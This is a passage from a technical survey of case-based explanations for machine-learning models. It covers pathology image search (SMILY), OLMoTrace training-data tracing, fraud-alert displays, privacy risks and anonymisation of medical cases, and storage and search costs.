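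Task difficulty is harder to separate from data type. CIFAR-10 photographs show familiar objects, while people judged incomes and biographies correctly only about 60% of the time on their own. A case adds little when the task is easy, and people may be unable to interpret it when the task is very unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues chose tasks between these extremes, which suit examples that supply a missing fact. *In Search of Verifiability (2023)* argues more generally that explanations rarely help people outperform a model because they rarely let people check its answer. Whatever the data type, a similar person's true income or profession lets people partly check the answer.

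Examples also helped with biographies, which take much longer to read than tweets. This is the best evidence against reading time as the main obstacle, but the study's conditions encouraged careful reading. A moderator watched each session, and participants had to think aloud and earned $35 for about 45 minutes. Someone who has to process hundreds of applications a day may skip the two extra biographies.

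An experiment could test whether length or retrieval is the problem by showing people texts of 20 and 200 words with equally relevant cases, and replacing half of the cases with random texts that have the same label. Even relevant cases should help less with the long texts if length is the problem, while relevant cases should help more than random ones at both lengths if retrieval is the problem. The same design would work for tables with 5 and 50 columns.

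Apart from Proto-lm, the text classifiers in these experiments were small, with accuracies or F1 scores between about 75% and 84%. Many current language models make fewer mistakes on such short texts, so people would see wrong advice less often. These models also write long answers that a single class label can't describe, and choosing between two professions does little to prepare people for judging whether a training text supports a paragraph.

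## Use in working systems

There is limited evidence from working systems, where people can ignore the cases they are shown, unlike participants in an experiment. Anyone can try OLMoTrace, which links a language model's output to matching training texts, and Google Cloud has offered developers a service that retrieves training examples. Pathologists and fraud analysts have evaluated two other tools, but the evaluations don't show that either became part of their daily work.

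### Similar-image search for pathologists

SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) searches digitised slides of human tissue. A slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, so a tumour 100 pixels across takes up a millionth of its area. A doctor who finds the right slide by its written diagnosis still has to find the tumour on it. In *Similar image search for histopathology*, Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) cut slides into patches of 300 by 300 pixels and used a network to turn each patch into 128 numbers. When a pathologist selects a region, SMILY returns the patches whose numbers are closest to the region's by straight-line distance.

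SMILY searches for similar tissue images and leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist, so it has no prediction to explain. Its network was trained on about 500 million images of things such as dogs, trees and manufactured objects, but not on tissue. Even so, for 62.0% of prostate queries, the top five results included a patch with the same tissue feature as the query, such as an artery or a nerve. The figure was 44.2% for an older method without a neural network and 28.3% for random choice.

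Which features matter changes from one search to the next. A pathologist may care about inflammation at one moment and want to ignore it at another. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, therefore added three ways to adjust a search:

- **By region.** The pathologist crops the image, and SMILY searches with the crop alone.
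- **By example.** The pathologist marks good results, and SMILY searches with the average of their vectors instead of the query's.
- **By concept.** The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

To build a slider, pathologists labelled images that show the concept, and a linear classifier learned to separate these images' vectors from others. The direction V at right angles to the classifier's boundary then stands for the concept. Setting the slider to s changes the query's vector q to

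q′ = q + sV

With q at (2, 1), V at (0, 1) and the slider at 0.5, SMILY retrieves the neighbours of (2, 1.5). Twenty labelled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In a blind comparison, pathologists rated how strongly the results showed the desired feature on a scale from 1 to 7, and the sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4. Extreme slider settings sometimes gave wrong results. For example, a search for the most fused glands returned some harmless tissue with similar-looking dots.

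Twelve pathologists then assessed six difficult prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with a conventional interface that only listed the nearest images.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | SMILY | Conventional interface |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Would continue using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

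All four differences were statistically significant, but diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. With 72 diagnoses in total, the study could have detected only a large difference in accuracy. Trust in SMILY rose without evidence that diagnoses improved. The last row measures an intention. Cai and colleagues call SMILY a prototype.

In Cai and colleagues' study, when a result surprised pathologists, they cropped out the part of the image they suspected and searched again to find out whether the search had gone wrong or they had missed something. To rule out alternatives, they also wanted to see the most similar images from different diagnoses, which a retriever limited to cases with the predicted label can't show. One risk is that a doctor can keep refining a search until the results support the diagnosis they already had in mind. Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions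 but recommend guarding against this.

### Training texts behind a language model's answer

The Allen Institute for AI added OLMoTrace to the public website where people can try its OLMo language models. OLMoTrace highlights parts of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and lists the documents that contain them. For one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

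Reading through so much text for every answer would take too long, so the system uses a suffix array, an index built in advance that lists the text's suffixes in alphabetical order. A suffix is everything from one position to the end. The sorted suffixes of "the cat saw the dog" begin with "cat", "dog", "saw", "the cat" and "the dog". This order puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. This takes about 40 steps, even with trillions of entries.

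OLMoTrace processes an answer as follows:

1. From each position in the answer, find the longest run of tokens that occurs in the training data. Runs can't continue past the end of a sentence. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens.
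3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by their BM25 score against the question and answer together.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations from the institute's internal use, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Step 2 would keep 23 runs for an answer of that length.

Users will often see a document that shares a phrase with the answer but is about something else. GPT-4o, whose ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's, judged 63.3% of the first-listed documents and 55.1% of the top five to be on the right topic.

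Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or as evidence or a citation for it. They still expect texts that share wording with the output to be likely influences. Their example is a calculation in a mathematics answer that also appears in the model's later training data. Matching texts are a reasonable place to look for influences, but a match alone can't confirm one, for the reasons given earlier.

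If OLMoTrace highlights nothing in a block of code, that is also only weak evidence that the model wrote it from scratch. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts a match. The researchers scored each search as 1 if the true source came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's average score was 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another method's. It did better on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

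OLMoTrace is open to the public, which makes it a working system but does not show that it improves anyone's understanding of the model. Liu and colleagues measured its speed and relevance, but not what members of the public conclude from its matches.

### Fraud alerts and a commercial service

There is little evidence of use for tabular data. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, built a display of similar past cases to help fraud analysts decide how far to trust a model's alert. Like COLE, their method compares cases by the explanations of their predictions instead of by their column values. Analysts at a major Dutch bank found the display useful and easy to use, but the experiments on images and text show that such opinions are poor predictors of better decisions.

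The result may not hold for credit, medicine or farming. Fraud detection suits case-based explanation unusually well because an investigator may have established whether a past alert was justified. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so the applicant's row records only the refusal. Showing that row to a loan officer can make a new decision look consistent with past ones, but it doesn't show that any of them were right.

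Google Cloud offers example-based explanations for image, text and tabular data. Its *Configure example-based explanations* lists settings for the data type, the number of neighbours, and a precise or fast search. Its post *Vertex AI Example-based Explanations improve ML via explainability* describes how retrieved pictures revealed that the training data contained only one bird in dark silhouette, so the developer knew to collect more. The post also suggests asking a person to label an image if five of its ten retrieved examples are birds and five are planes. These vendor illustrations don't show how many customers use the service or what they gain from it.

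### What a case reveals about other people

Unlike a feature score for income, a retrieved case shows an applicant another customer's record, which may be identifiable even with the name removed.

Medical images can identify patients by their anatomy. *Hide Identity, Preserve Pathology* (Akhter, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) describes biometric signatures in chest X-rays that make identification attacks possible. An attacker who has one named X-ray of a person could use it to find that person's other X-rays and diagnoses in a case base.

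Texts contain names and addresses, and a program that deletes these can still leave a description that fits only one person. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace may make personal data and copyrighted text in the training data easier to find. The tool shows 80 tokens around a match, and up to 500 on request. Shorter excerpts reproduce less of a protected work but make it harder to judge the match in context.

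In tables, a combination of ordinary columns can identify someone. Suppose a bank has 100,000 applicants and shows their age (50 values), sex (2) and postcode (200). This gives 20,000 combinations, averaging five applicants each. Adding 20 occupations gives 400,000 combinations. If the applicants were spread over these at random, about 78% would be the only person with their combination, and someone who knew those four facts could learn their income. Using ten-year age bands and ten large regions would raise the average to 50 people per combination, but the viewer could no longer see how close in age the two applicants are. Counterfactual rows made by Keane and Smyth's method reveal much less, because they take at most two values from another applicant and the rest from the query.

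Sometimes the organisation that uses a network doesn't have its training data. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work with any language model if the company running it has the full training data. A business that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have it. The same problem arises in federated learning, where several hospitals train one network without pooling their images. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) proposes generating artificial chest X-rays as cases, but leaves open how to guarantee that these don't reveal real patients.

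A hospital can also build a case base from its own records and search it with the network's representations. SMILY, for example, searches slides that its network never trained on. Such cases can show what the network treats as similar, but not errors in its training data.

### Anonymised X-rays as cases

Instead of withholding a patient's image, a hospital could alter it. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) sets three requirements for such an image: a person can still interpret it, it doesn't identify the patient, and it keeps the evidence that made it a useful explanation. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, try to meet them as follows:

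1. An encoder turns the X-ray into three vectors, one for the patient's identity, one for the disease and one for everything else.
2. A decoder turns the three vectors back into an image.
3. During training, the program swaps one vector for another patient's, decodes the result and encodes it again. It penalises any change in the two vectors that it didn't swap, so that the three become independent.
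4. A second network learns to generate new identity vectors that are realistic but far from those of real patients.
5. To anonymise an X-ray, the program replaces its identity vector with a generated one and decodes the result.

The system was trained on 6,000 chest X-rays and tested on 300 others, half of which showed fluid around the lungs. A recognition network matched 77.24% of the original X-rays to the right patient but only 10.63% of the anonymised ones. It also wrongly matched 13.95% of the originals to a different patient, so the 10.63% is no higher than its usual rate of false matches.

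Giving X-rays another patient's identity lowered the accuracy of a disease classifier from 81.73% to 78.41%, or about ten more errors in 300 images. Much of the visible change came from encoding and decoding. On a scale of structural similarity where identical images score 100%, an X-ray scored 65.46% after encoding and decoding alone, and 61.55% when its identity was also replaced.

These figures don't measure fidelity to the network being explained. A retriever selects an X-ray because its representation is close to the query's, but anonymising the X-ray changes that representation, which may no longer be close. Replacing the identity can also change the shape of the torso, so a heat map computed for the original may not fit the anonymised image. Before showing the anonymised image, a developer should run the network on it and check both the prediction and the distance to the query.

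The privacy result may also be too optimistic, because the anonymiser had learned to fool a recognition network of the same kind. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, tested their own anonymiser against networks that had trained on its output to recognise whether two X-rays belong to the same patient. Anonymising one or both X-rays lowered the networks' AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.974 to 0.791, which is still far from guessing. Training disease classifiers on the altered images and testing them on real ones lowered their average AUC over 14 findings from 0.812 to 0.786. For emphysema, which shows up as a faint texture, the anonymisation step alone lowered the AUC by 0.034. Anonymising an X-ray chosen to explain a prediction of emphysema might therefore remove the texture that made it a good case.

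In *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations*, Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues replaced the real images with synthetic ones. They generated 1,000 chest X-rays, deleted 161 that looked too much like a real patient's, and retrieved cases from the rest. A radiologist agreed with the intended diagnosis for 53 of 75 synthetic images (70.67%) and 19 of 25 real ones (76.00%), which are too few images to establish a difference. The researchers call the anonymity unproven. Like the generated moles discussed earlier, a synthetic X-ray also has no confirmed diagnosis, whereas an anonymised one may.

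### Storage and search costs

Storing representations is cheap. One million representations of 768 numbers, at four bytes each, take up

1,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 3.1 gigabytes

before any index. This fits into a laptop's memory. A computer that reads 20 gigabytes per second can compare a query with all of them in about 0.15 seconds. Gradients need far more space, as this estimate for a million texts shows:

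| Stored for each text | Numbers | Total for a million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Representation from BERT-base | 768 | 3.1 gigabytes |
| Gradient compressed to 4,096 numbers | 4,096 | 16 gigabytes |
| Full gradient of BERT-base | 110 million | 440 terabytes |
| Full gradient of a 7-billion-weight model | 7 billion | 28,000 terabytes |

Storing a full gradient for each of the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would take about 400 million terabytes. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable at this scale. OLMoTrace keeps its exact-match index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks, or about 9 bytes per training token. Storing one representation for every 100 tokens would take about 140 terabytes, so the exact-match index is also smaller than a searchable store of passage representations.

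Image collections grow quickly because each image contains many patches. For each patch of 270,000 pixel values, SMILY stores 1,024 numbers that represent eight rotated and mirrored versions of the patch. Hegde and colleagues put the extra storage at 0.4%, which is consistent with one byte per number. Four bytes per number would add about 1.5%.

Searching a large collection is harder than storing it. A simple program on one machine took 25 seconds to search 10 million patches, so a billion would take about 42 minutes at the same rate. With 400 computers and a better index, Hegde and colleagues reduced the median search time for about a billion patches to 1.3 seconds. Indexes often save time by grouping similar vectors and searching only the groups nearest to the query. This can miss the true nearest neighbour, so developers should compare a sample of the fast results with those from an exact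 search.

Each time the developer retrains the network, they have to process the whole case base again, because the new version computes different representations. At 1,000 images per second, a million images take about 17 minutes, but a billion patches take more than 11 days on the same machine. If the developer skips this step, the search compares the new network's representation of the query with the old network's representations of the cases, and the distances no longer measure similarity.
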